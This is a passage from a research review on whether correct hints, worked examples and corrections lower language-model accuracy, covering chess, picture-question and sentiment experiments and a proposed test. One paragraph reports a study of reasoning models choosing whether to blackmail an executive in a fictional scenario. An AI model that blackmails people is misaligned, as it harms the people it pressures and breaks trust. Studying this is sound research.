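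Kolasani and colleagues state in an appendix that the proper baseline is the standard setup with FEN. Against that baseline, o4-mini fell from 95.0 to 86.7 without the list of legal moves, and Grok fell from 63.3 to 36.7. The list had helped both models, so this is not a case of correct information doing harm.

Thirty games can show only large differences. In a longer series of 74 games with the standard setup, o4-mini scored 70.9%, which works out to 32 wins, 41 draws and one loss. With results like these, the 95% margin of error on a 30-game score is about 9 percentage points in either direction. The fall from 95.0% to 86.7% is about 8 percentage points and could be chance. Grok's fall of about 27 percentage points is much harder to explain that way.

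The same goes for the gain when the legal moves were always in the prompt. It raised o4-mini from 73.3 to 93.3, or six points over 30 games, although the model could have asked for the same list in the standard setup. How the model got the list mattered here, and the list itself did no harm. Kolasani and colleagues think the models struggle to choose the right action when they have to request information. o4-mini's main weakness was drawing more than half of its games against an opponent that moves at random. Following the rules of the exchange wasn't the problem, since none of its 74 standard games ended because it failed to do so.

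The last two rows of the table come closest in this study to testing a hint. They differ only in that the last row's prompt also lists the game's earlier moves, which are true and at least somewhat relevant. Both scores fell, but o4-mini lost only half a point over 30 games, the equivalent of one win becoming a draw. Grok lost one and a half points. When Kolasani and colleagues added the earlier moves to the standard setup instead, both scores rose, to 76.7 for o4-mini and 75.0 for Grok.

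The models also played better moves. Blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, fell from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's moves and from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok's. These figures give little support to the idea that the history of the game does harm.

### Hints about pictures

Of the four studies, only *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) measures gain and harm rates directly. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues trained a small model to write short hints for larger models that answer multiple-choice questions about photographs. A hint directs the larger model to the relevant part of the photograph and to two plausible readings it should distinguish between, without giving away the answer. Training rewarded the small model when a hint corrected a wrong answer and penalized it when a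 hint made a correct answer wrong.

Hou and colleagues tested the hints on 1,145 questions from A-OKVQA, a benchmark that combines pictures with general knowledge. They also ran the same questions without hints as a control.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with hints | Gain rate | Harm rate | Harm rate on a rerun without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
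| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.4% | 88.1% | 45.8% | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Across the three models, 126 correct answers became wrong with the hints, compared with 68 on the rerun without them, and 326 wrong answers became correct, compared with 59. Subtracting the rerun's changes leaves about 267 answers fixed by the hints and about 58 spoiled by them. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 to 11.5 points for all three models on three other benchmarks.

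The hints made far more correct answers wrong on one of these, VCR, a set of questions about film stills. Haiku's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.0% because the hints corrected about 660 of its 5,000 answers, but they also made roughly 490 wrong, or 16% of those it had originally gotten right. Some of the 490 would have changed on a rerun even without hints.

The hints behind these harm rates were not necessarily correct. The small model wrote them without knowing the answers, and it got 77.6% of the A-OKVQA questions right when it answered them itself, so some of its hints probably pointed to the wrong thing. Hou and colleagues inspected 100 hints by hand, but only to check that they did not reveal the answer. Misdirected hints can do harm, since Haiku's harm rate rose to 10.2% and its accuracy fell to 74.9% when the small model wrote its hint from a different picture. Poor hints may therefore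 account for many of the 58 extra spoiled answers.

Hou and colleagues also gave hints from the same training method to stronger models, one of which was just below the break-even point. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a baseline accuracy of 91.9%, had a gain rate of 28.0% and a harm rate of 2.3%, which puts the break-even point at about 92.5%. The hints raised its accuracy by 0.17 points, or two questions out of 1,145. A model with the same two rates and a baseline of 95% would have lost about 0.8 points.

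Accuracy did fall in one of the study's comparisons. Hou and colleagues replaced the hint with an answer from another small model, which they had trained on A-OKVQA questions. A typical message named the model, the option it chose, and its confidence, such as 87%. The small model got 85.8% of the questions right, more than any of the three larger models did alone. With its answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite improved from 82.9% to 86.1% and GPT-5 Nano from 84.4% to 85.1%, but Haiku fell from 78.3% to 75.0%. Haiku would have scored over ten points higher if it had copied every answer it received.

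Haiku's drop in accuracy is a failure by Good's standard, but it is less clear that correct answers caused it. Haiku changed 99 correct answers to wrong ones, and the small model was wrong on about 163 questions, so false hints could account for all 99.

The totals show that Haiku made poor use of correct answers. The small model answered 982 questions correctly, but Haiku, after seeing its answers, got only 859 right. Haiku therefore failed at least 123 questions after seeing the correct answer. To know how many of these it failed because of the hint, we would need to count the ones it had answered correctly before. Hou and colleagues suspect that Haiku sometimes second-guessed its own correct answer after reading another model's.

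### What separates the falls from the rises

The largest accuracy gains start from low baselines, where the model has few correct answers to lose. Correct facts raised accuracy on Canedo's one-fact questions from 0.17 to 0.87, and Roig's advice raised Qwen3 4B's successes from about 1 to 26 out of 30. Baselines were also low for two results described earlier, GPT-4o's gain when Marioriyad and colleagues gave it the final answer and the gains on six-fact chains when Detkov and colleagues put every fact in the prompt.

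The drops in accuracy that hold up under scrutiny start from higher baselines, at 0.55 for Canedo's four-fact questions, 70% for Qwen3 235B and 78% for Haiku. The formula for gains and losses predicts roughly this pattern. It would also explain why Roig's hints helped the original release of Qwen3 235B, which had a baseline of 46%, but hurt the newer one.

The effect of a hint also depends on its form and on the model that receives it, not just on the baseline. On the same A-OKVQA questions and from the same baseline, Haiku gained 6.0 points with hints about where to look and lost 3.2 with hints that contained another model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano had higher baselines than Haiku and benefited from both kinds of hint.

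Other results don't support a general rule that prompts should tell models where to look and not what to answer. GPT-4o did much better when the prompt supplied the final answer. Roig's advice to look at the schema first clearly tells a model where to look, but it was part of the package that hurt Qwen3 235B. Almost the same package had raised the average score on the easier task to near perfect.

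Completeness is a more promising explanation. A list of legal moves is complete, and so is a prompt with every fact in the chain. The facts given for most of Canedo's four-fact questions left out the answer, and Roig's advice left the agent to write all of its queries itself. An incomplete hint gives the model more opportunities to go wrong. The hints about pictures were deliberately incomplete, yet they raised accuracy for all three models on every benchmark. But those hints came from training that rewarded hints that worked and penalised hints that turned correct answers into wrong ones. Handwritten hints don't go through that training, so these results may not show how ordinary incomplete hints affect accuracy.

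Accuracy probably falls when a hint displaces a method that was working. Qwen3 235B had been copying values correctly, and the models in Canedo's study had been answering from memory. But this explanation nearly restates what it means for a hint to do harm, and it doesn't help anyone identify in advance which hints to avoid.

None of these experiments tested the Tesla case, in which a model that can already answer a two-hop question is given only the correct bridge entity and must answer at once. The agents could run code, the chess models could reason before each move, and Hou and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each answer. Detkov and colleagues required direct answers, but their prompts contained every fact in the chain.

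That experiment would take few resources. With the bridge entity in the prompt, a two-hop question requires only one more fact, so a model that recalls single facts as reliably as Claude Opus 4.5 should answer nearly all such questions correctly. Even a harm rate of 3% or 4% would then be noticeable, as long as adding a neutral sentence of the same length didn't produce it too.

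## Correct examples and corrections that lower accuracy

Demonstrations provide some of the clearest evidence that correct information can cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. A demonstration shows the solution to a different question, so the model has to infer what the example implies about the new one, and it can get this wrong even when the example is correct.

### What a model picks up from an example

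Demonstrations show a model the answers to the examples, the format of the reply, the range of possible answers and the kind of text to expect. They also suggest which features of the input matter, and a correct example can mislead the model about this because several features may fit the same answers.

Suppose a model has to label hotel reviews as positive or negative, and every demonstration in its prompt happens to begin with "I can't say". The model could get every label right either by judging the whole sentence or by reversing the sentiment of the adjective.

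| Sentence | Correct label | Judge the whole sentence | Reverse the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't say the food was good." | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| "I can't say the room was dirty." | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| "I can't say the staff were helpful." | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| New question: "I can say the view was lovely." | Positive | Positive | Negative |

A model that would normally judge the whole sentence might switch to reversing adjectives after reading the three demonstrations, and so get the new question wrong. An ideal reasoner choosing between these two rules would not switch, because both fit the demonstrations equally well. A single ordinary example, such as "I can say the bed was comfortable" with the label "positive", would rule out reversal.

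### Edited examples in sentiment, logic and arithmetic

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They used "task-preserving perturbations", which change a demonstration's text and pair the new text with its correct answer. If g(x) is the correct answer to x, the demonstration (x, g(x)) becomes (x′, g(x′)). In a label-updating perturbation, the answer changes too. For example, the label changes from positive to negative when "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" becomes "I can't say...". In a target-preserving perturbation, the original answer is still correct.

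The sentiment experiments used label-updating edits, with 32 demonstrations in each prompt and an instruction to output only "positive" or "negative". The control replaced the sentences in the demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The models answered directly, and each score with demonstrations is an average over 100 random selections of demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | 32 edited | 32 neutral |
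|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

This experiment directly tests whether correct demonstrations lower accuracy. Gemma 4 2B got every test sentence right without demonstrations and 83.2% right with them. Every error it made with them was therefore on a sentence it had previously got right, which gives a harm rate of 16.8%. It stayed at 100% with the neutral sentences, so extra text alone can't explain the fall. For Llama-2-7B, the harm rate was at least 41%. However, the test set was formulaic and small, and the scores without demonstrations are all consistent with a set of 110 sentences. Accuracy also hardly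 changed for the largest model in every family except Llama-2.

Ordinary demonstrations lowered accuracy even more when the test sentences were edited. Llama-2-7B got 93.6% of those sentences right with no demonstrations and 48.0% with 32 ordinary ones, about the same as guessing. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 79.1% to 37.3%. The demonstrations were correct, typical and closely related to the question, so a user would have had no reason to suspect them.

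The target-preserving edits mostly made worked examples less useful but not harmful. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight worked logic puzzles and shuffled the premises, leaving the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen2.5 14B scored 74.5% with the original examples, 67.6% with the edited ones and 56.5% with none. Three of the twelve models scored lower with the edited examples than with none, but two of those, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B, had already lost a point or two with the original examples.

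For arithmetic, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there were. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% on the more complex problems, while the 13B and 70B versions didn't get worse. But on the simple problems, the 70B model lost 6.4 points. Qiu and colleagues give no arithmetic scores without worked examples, so we can't tell whether the edited examples were worse than none.

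### Evidence shift

Qiu and colleagues explain the falls as a shift in the evidence from which the model infers its task. They suppose that it gives each demonstration some weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If m is the total weight on the edited demonstrations, then:

evidence used = (1 − m) × ordinary demonstrations + m × edited demonstrations

If 8 of the 32 demonstrations are edited and all have equal weight, m is 0.25. If the model gave each edited demonstration three times the weight of an ordinary one, m would be 0.5.

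A demonstration's usefulness is the error rate without it minus the error rate with it. Unlike correctness, usefulness depends on the rest of the prompt and the questions that follow, as well as on the demonstration itself. If edited demonstrations make up a share m of the total weight, removing one of weight w reduces that share to (m − w)/(1 − w). If errors on ordinary questions increase with m, removing the demonstration reduces those errors, so its usefulness on those questions is negative even though it is correct.

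The weak point of this account is its "if" condition, which assumes roughly what the experiment found. Nobody has measured the weights, so they can be set to whatever values fit the results. With 28 of 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 70.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8% when they came last and 85.2% when they came first. The account can fit both results by giving the two models different weights. Qiu and colleagues call it an "explanatory abstraction" and not a complete mechanism.

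Evidence shift does predict that edited demonstrations should help with edited questions. Replacing all the ordinary demonstrations with edited ones raised accuracy on those questions for 11 of 15 models, and took Qwen2.5 32B from 37.3% to 99.2%. But evidence shift doesn't explain why Qwen3.5 2B fell from 39.2% to 15.8%. That is far below chance for a question with two possible answers, so the model must have learned something systematic and wrong from examples that matched the test.

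The idea of weights does capture one way these models differ from an ideal reasoner. A single ordinary demonstration should have been enough to rule out reversal, but Llama-2-7B scored only 80.3% on ordinary sentences when 8 of the 32 demonstrations were still ordinary.

### Worked solutions for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can also do worse with good examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five of them on AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA Diamond. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, along with detailed solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, one solved example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three.

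A baseline with no examples is the right comparison. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller drops in accuracy mean little on their own, but every model got worse on both tests. The main weakness is the lack of a neutral control, because the solutions were long and long text can make answers worse whatever it contains.

Wang and colleagues think the models sometimes treated a similar question as the same one. In their main illustration, the test problem is about numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The retrieved example splits the same digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues present this as a misapplied shortcut.

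The conclusion the model took from the example is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and for a multiple of 11, the two sums must differ by 0, 11, 22 and so on. Two whole numbers that add up to 36 differ by an even number, which rules out 11. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but the four smallest digits already add up to 10. The model may still have left out this argument, or made a later error by not requiring the last digit to be even.

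The examples did contain useful information. When Wang and colleagues had models compare the example problem with the new one, extract a strategy, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.0 points higher on AIME and 4.8 points higher on GPQA than it did without examples. Part of that gain may come from the extra reasoning.

### Corrections that taught models to reverse themselves

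In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested whether telling a model about its past mistakes helps more than showing it someone else's solutions. They used four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and 17 text classification datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic and hate speech.

1. The model labelled a new text with the help of eight demonstrations.
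2. It then labelled each of the eight demonstration texts, using the other seven as demonstrations.
3. A second prompt listed the eight texts, each with the model's "predicted label" and the "correct label". It ended with the new text and the model's own first label for it, and asked for the correct label.

When none of the eight predicted labels were wrong, the second prompt gave the same results as the first. Once two were wrong, it did significantly worse on average across models and datasets. When all eight were wrong, the scores collapsed.

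Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models, but their detailed results suggest a more specific explanation. The correct label differed from the predicted one in all eight examples, so a model could learn to always change its first answer. With only two possible labels, this would turn a score of 90% into 10%. The table compares that prediction with the results on three balanced review datasets, two about films (SST-2 and MR) and one about products (CR). The scores are macro-F1, an average over the labels that is close to accuracy on balanced data.

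| Model and dataset | Ordinary demonstrations | If the model reversed every answer | With eight corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, SST-2 | 86.0 | 14.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MR | 81.8 | 18.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CR | 91.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SST-2 | 90.6 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MR | 90.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CR | 84.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |

The match is very close. The models seem to have learned a rule that fit all eight corrections, and then used it to reject correct answers in the prompt. On CR, Llama's harm rate was at least about 91%.

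Each correction was true, but together they were unrepresentative. Llama mislabels about 9% of CR texts, but every example in the prompt corrected a mistake. Even an ideal reasoner would be misled if it assumed that the researchers had picked the examples at random. A random set of eight would include about one correction, and at that level the scores hardly differ. Corrections could also help when there were many possible labels. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, Llama's score rose from 81.6 to 86.6 when six of the eight first labels were wrong, but fell to 12.8 when all eight were.

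### Explanations of mistakes

Wrong answers did much less harm in a study of mathematics problems, where explanations of the errors seemed to be what lowered accuracy. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight demonstrations in one of three forms: a question with a correct worked answer, a question with a wrong answer followed by a correct worked one, or the second form with an added explanation of what was wrong. The models then solved new problems, corrected wrong answers, or judged whether an answer or a single step was right.

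Prompts without the explanations did better than prompts with them in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average difference was 1.9 points on solving new problems and 2.2 on correcting wrong answers. Some gaps were larger. An updated version of Cohere's Command R+ model solved 86.3% of a set of school arithmetic problems without the explanations, 82.0% with them, and 75.6% when it saw only correct answers.

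The explanations may not have been necessary. People rated the models' own accounts of mistakes from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.01 when the prompt included sample explanations, 0.98 when it included only the wrong and right answers, and 0.68 when it included only correct answers.

The published version of the paper, *No Need for Explanations*, adds an analysis of overfitting, meaning that the model follows the particular explanations in the prompt too closely. It reports evidence of overfitting and concludes that explanations "over-constrain the model". That would be another case of a model treating incidental features of correct examples as part of the task. But GPT-4 wrote the explanations, so some may have been wrong. The comparison is also between two kinds of demonstration, with no score for the question alone, so it doesn't show that the explanations turned a useful prompt into a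 harmful one.

The results on wrong answers are easier to reconcile with those of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense than they seem. When Alazraki and colleagues asked a model to solve a new problem, the prompt contained no earlier answer to that problem for the model to change. When they asked it to correct an answer, the answer really was wrong.

### From examples to hinted components

Like the correct examples and corrections, the sentence "Tesla died at 86" is true, so any harm it does must come from how the model uses it. But it can't mislead by analogy in the way a demonstration can. A model shown the question about Mozart's age, with the answer "bromine", has to decide what carries over to Tesla, and it could repeat "bromine" because the questions look alike. The hinted component is already about Tesla, so the model has no rule to infer from it, and evidence shift gives little reason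 to expect harm.

A more general theory covers both cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Gap Correction Helps*, represent the model's error as a vector e, the difference between its answer and the correct one, and the effect of added information as a second vector g. The new error is e + g. If θ is the angle between g and the direction that would cancel the error, the new error is smaller only when

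|g| < 2|e| cos θ

Information that points in exactly the right direction (cos θ = 1) therefore does harm if it pushes more than twice as far as needed. When the model can already solve a question, e should be small, so even a modest push could overshoot. This would explain why hints do harm on easy tasks, but the experiments used only questions that the models had failed without help, so they could not have shown a correct answer becoming wrong. In this theory, the model gives the information too much influence, which is the opposite of discounting it.

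The correction experiment falls between the two cases because its prompts included a hint about the question itself, the model's own first label. That label was usually right, but the examples led the models to reject it. Examples can therefore change how a model responds to a hint. A researcher who tests the Tesla sentence in a prompt with solved examples should include correct hints in some of those examples, and compare the results with those from a prompt without examples.

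## The idea that a model discounts the part it is given

One explanation for harmful hints is discounting, in which the model gives part of a problem less weight or effort once the prompt has supplied the result for that part, and so handles it worse than it would have without help. This is a conjecture, since no published experiment seems to have tested it directly. Several studies do show how models treat correct information they didn't produce, and some of their results count against the conjecture.

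### Distrust, neglect and removal

A model could discount a hint in at least three ways, and each would lead to different mistakes. The names below describe what the model does with the hint and don't imply that it has suspicions.

In distrust, the model treats the stated value as suspect and replaces it. Told that Tesla died at 86, it may use 87 instead. This is a natural mistake because subtracting his birth year, 1856, from his death year, 1943, gives 87, but he died in January, before his birthday. The model then answers "francium", which is element 87.

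In neglect, the model answers the original question as if the prompt contained no hint. It has to recall Tesla's age itself, and it makes the same mistakes it would have made without the hint. If it occasionally answers "francium" to the question alone, it will do so equally often with the hint.

In removal, the model treats the hinted component as already handled and answers what remains as a different question. People do something similar in conversation. If someone mentions that Tesla died at 86 and then asks a question, they probably want to know something other than his age, so the listener sets the age aside. But this question needs the age, because it gives the atomic number of the element. Without that number, the model might fall back on a familiar element such as hydrogen.

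Removal leads to a more specific prediction when a question adds two facts. For example, Tesla's age at death plus the atomic number of uranium is 86 + 92 = 178.

| Version | What the model does with the stated 86 | Answer to the element question | Answer to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Replaces it with 87 | Francium | 179 |
| Neglect | Ignores it and recalls the age | Radon, or its usual mistake | 178, or its usual mistake |
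| Removal | Leaves the age out | An unrelated element, such as hydrogen | 92 |

If a model can already answer a question, it should still get the right answer when it ignores the hint. Neglect can therefore make a hint useless, but something else must also go wrong for the hint to lower accuracy. For example, the model might recall the age less carefully because a value is already in the prompt.

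Mild distrust has the same problem. A model that sets the stated value aside and looks up the age itself will arrive at 86. It does worse only if it takes the statement as a reason to avoid 86.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that discounting makes correct hints harmful has three premises.

1. When the prompt states the result of a component, the model treats that component differently.
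2. The different treatment is less accurate than the model's own recall.
3. The loss from this is greater than the help that the hint gives.

Let a be the model's accuracy on the bare question. With the hint, suppose that the model discounts the stated value in a share d of cases, chosen at random, and has accuracy v in those cases. In the rest it uses the stated value and has accuracy u. Its accuracy with the hint is then (1 − d)u + dv. If u is higher than v, this is lower than a when

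d > (u − a) / (u − v)

The premises are that d is above zero, v is below a, and d is large enough to satisfy the inequality.

Suppose the model gets 99% right when it uses the stated value and 50% when it discounts it. If its baseline accuracy is 95%, the hint lowers accuracy once the model discounts it in just over 8% of cases, compared with about 80% of cases if the baseline is 60%. So even fairly rare discounting could lower accuracy on solved tasks.

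### Whether models treat a stated result differently

Models do sometimes leave correct information unused. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 hard mathematics questions along with clues that revealed the answer. The model often ignored the clue and worked on the original question. For many of the clues, it did this more than 85% of the time.

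That looks like neglect, but it doesn't show a hint doing harm. METR used only questions that the model had failed in all of ten attempts, so its measured accuracy could not fall. The clues were also often presented as leaked material, such as grading code, and the model may have avoided them for that reason.

In 2026, researchers repeated an older Anthropic experiment with simpler hints, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was A. They tested thirty models, ten of them from the Claude family, and all followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted a hint only if it disagreed with the model's unaided answer, so the correct hints all concerned questions that the model had first got wrong. When asked again without a hint, the models got about 41% of those questions right at least once in five attempts, so some of the correct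 answers credited to hints were probably luck.

Still, distrust does not easily explain the gap. A model that rejects false hints more often than true ones is probably comparing them with facts learned in training, and "Tesla died at 86" should pass that comparison.

There is better evidence that models give less weight to text that they would not have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, inserted sentences into the chain of thought of reasoning models that were deciding whether to blackmail an executive in a fictional company. Sentences discouraging blackmail hardly changed how often the models chose it when the sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled repeatedly from the model until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning at that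 point. About a quarter of the outside sentences had no effect on the reasoning just after them, compared with 11% of the sentences the model wrote for that context.

This supports the first premise in general but doesn't help much with the Tesla case. The result depended on whether the model could plausibly have written the sentence itself, and "Tesla died at 86" is exactly what a model would write before answering radon. The experiment also concerned decisions rather than facts, and in a decision a sentence has to compete with other considerations.

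The nearest published example of distrust involves partial solutions to mathematics problems. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) placed the first part of a stronger model's correct reasoning at the start of a weaker model's chain of thought. They tested ten weaker models on problems that each model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The models then solved 26.7% of the problems on average, although 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the correct answer. Li and Goyal report that the models often failed to recognise correct reasoning, rejected the answer they had been given and turned to a wrong approach.

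Here a model does replace a correct result with an incorrect one. But it could rarely solve the problem itself, so it was poorly placed to check the result. Li and Goyal don't report how often this happened among the cases that contained the answer. Nothing in their setup would indicate to the model that another model had written the text.

Models also fail to make full use of correct feedback on their mistakes. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer a question and, if it was wrong, gave it an explanation of the mistake and let it try again, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanations with access to the correct answer, and a filter masked that answer wherever it appeared in them. On AIME, the best models stayed 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

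Jiang and colleagues classified the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. They attributed 63–100% of these errors, depending on the benchmark and the version, to the model failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's initial confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words, and its final accuracy. This counts against the idea that a model overrides a hint because it is more confident in its own answer. Familiarity with the subject didn't explain the resistance to hints either. Their experiment could not have shown harm, because they stopped working on a question as soon as the model got it right.

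If models do distrust hints, the stated source of a hint should matter, and there is some evidence that it does. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models challenge a false statement less often when the prompt attributes it to a textbook than when it attributes it to a friend. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that changing the stated author of an answer changed how models rated it. But in one matched test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either label.

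The strongest objection to the first premise is that a statement's content and position matter much more than its source. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B advice about multiple-choice questions. Moving a claim between the system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions, and the user's message changed the error rate by only a few points if the claim's position stayed the same. A correct worked answer in the prompt protected the model against bad advice whether the prompt presented the answer as the model's own work or someone else's.

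The model also didn't generally give claims too little weight. When Ni placed a false answer and a false rationale before the question, the error rate rose from 1% to 67% on questions the model otherwise almost never missed. It's hard to see why a model that accepts false claims this often would reject a true one that matches the answer it would give anyway.

Ni did find that the model discounted correct information in one situation. When the prompt already contained a wrong worked answer, adding a bare note with the correct one often failed to change the model's response. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar tendency. Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o and o1-preview were more likely to keep their first choice when it was visible to them than when it was hidden. But Gemma and GPT-4o also gave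 opposing advice more weight than an ideal reasoner would. A model that answers the Tesla question directly has no earlier choice or worked answer in its prompt, so these results don't suggest that it would underrate the hint.

### Whether the changed treatment is worse than recall

The main problem with the second premise is that a model that ignores the hint can still recall Tesla's age. The simple form of neglect, where v equals a, therefore fails.

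Experiments on models' internal workings pose a further difficulty for this idea, because they suggest that a supplied bridge entity can work better than a recalled one. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied two-hop questions such as who is the head of state of a certain person's country, where the country is the bridge entity. Shi replaced the model's hidden state (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) at the phrase describing the country with the hidden state that the original model produces when it reads the country's name. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 51% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 43% to 57% for Llama-3-8B and from 45% to 58% for Qwen3-8B.

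The second lookup starts using the bridge entity in the middle layers, so when Shi inserted the entity in the late layers, it was too late to help. A hint in the prompt shouldn't have this problem, because the number 86 is available from the first layer.

A defender of discounting can reply that Shi put the entity exactly where the second lookup reads it. But with the Tesla sentence, the question still contains the phrase "the age at which Tesla died", and the model has to connect that phrase with the 86 in the earlier sentence. If it fails to, the 86 isn't available where the model needs it.

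Shi's main experiment shows that a model can recall a fact and still fail to use it. Shi trained models on new facts, for example that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could recall these facts 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on them, compared with 51–54% for the same chains with the original facts. The second lookup often still used the old country. In Qwen2.5, the hidden state near the end of the reading stage was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before the training.

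This is the best reason to take the second premise seriously, since it shows that a model can repeat a fact it has been given and still reason with a different one. But it is only an analogy, because Shi's models received the new facts through training rather than a prompt, and those facts contradicted the old ones. The hint "Tesla died at 86" agrees with the old value, so a second lookup that used the old value instead of the hint would still return 86.

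This objection doesn't apply to removal, because the model doesn't fall back on its own recall. But there is even less evidence for removal. The closest is Canedo's finding that models did worse when they saw a question one step at a time, but the researcher, not the model, had split up the question.

### Whether the loss outweighs the help

The obvious objection to the third premise is that correct hints usually help. Marioriyad and colleagues found that correct hints raised accuracy on every dataset they tried, including MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which GPT-4o scored 78.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 92.5% without a hint. If the models discounted the hints, they didn't do so often enough to cancel the benefit. The objection is weaker for solved tasks, where the model makes few mistakes for a hint to fix.

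*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing how the effect of a correct answer changes as a model's baseline accuracy rises. The study gave nine models a correct candidate answer and compared the change in accuracy with how well each model did on similar questions without one. The benefit shrank towards zero as competence rose. In three models, it crossed zero exactly once, which suggests that correct answers lowered accuracy on the questions those models knew best. In most of the others, it approached zero without crossing.

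This result suggests that correct hints can harm a model on solved tasks, but it doesn't show that discounting is the cause, because the hint was the final answer rather than the result of one component. A fitted curve can also dip below zero by chance when the true effect is close to zero.

A hint that only repeats the question is useful for testing this idea because it gives the model almost no help, so even occasional discounting should lower accuracy. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) used such hints in questions about spatial relations in pictures, restating which object played which role. In a control condition, the hints swapped the roles, which made them false.

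| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Change with a correct hint (95% interval) | Change with a swapped hint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 88.0% | −1.4 points (−4.0 to +1.2) | −10.6 points (−14.8 to −6.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.9% | +0.9 points (−1.2 to +3.1) | −2.3 points (−4.9 to +0.5) |

The swapped hints clearly lowered Qwen3's score, so their content did affect its answers. The correct hints made no clear difference to either model. Discounting could still have lowered Qwen3's score by up to about 4 points, but there's no sign of a large loss.

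Of the three versions, neglect has the most evidence but is the least likely to explain harm. Removal could easily explain harm, but there is hardly any evidence that it happens. Distrust is somewhere between the two. Models do sometimes replace correct results with wrong ones, but so far researchers have seen this mainly on problems the models could rarely solve.

### A test that would separate the versions

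To tell the versions apart, a researcher needs questions on which each version leads to a different wrong answer. Sums of two facts work well because she can give either fact as a hint and can often tell from the total which fact the model got wrong. The earlier precautions for testing solved questions also apply, including a separate screening round and a neutral sentence as a control. The model should answer directly, except when the researcher asks it to restate the hint.

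1. Ask for each fact separately, many times, and record the wrong values that the model sometimes gives. It might give 87 for Tesla's age, for example, or 238 for uranium, which is the mass number of the most common isotope. Keep only pairs of facts whose likely mistakes lead to different totals.
2. Hint one component at a time, so that some prompts state Tesla's age and others state uranium's atomic number.
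3. Use the wrong totals to locate the error. A total of 179 means that the model probably used 87 for the age, and 324 means that it probably used 238 for uranium.
4. Vary the stated source of the hint. Give no source in some prompts, an encyclopedia in others, and an anonymous online comment in the rest.
5. In a separate condition, ask the model to restate the hint in one sentence and then answer immediately.
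6. Also ask "What is 86 plus the atomic number of uranium?" If the model fails this, the problem lies in the rest of the task and not in how it treats the hint.

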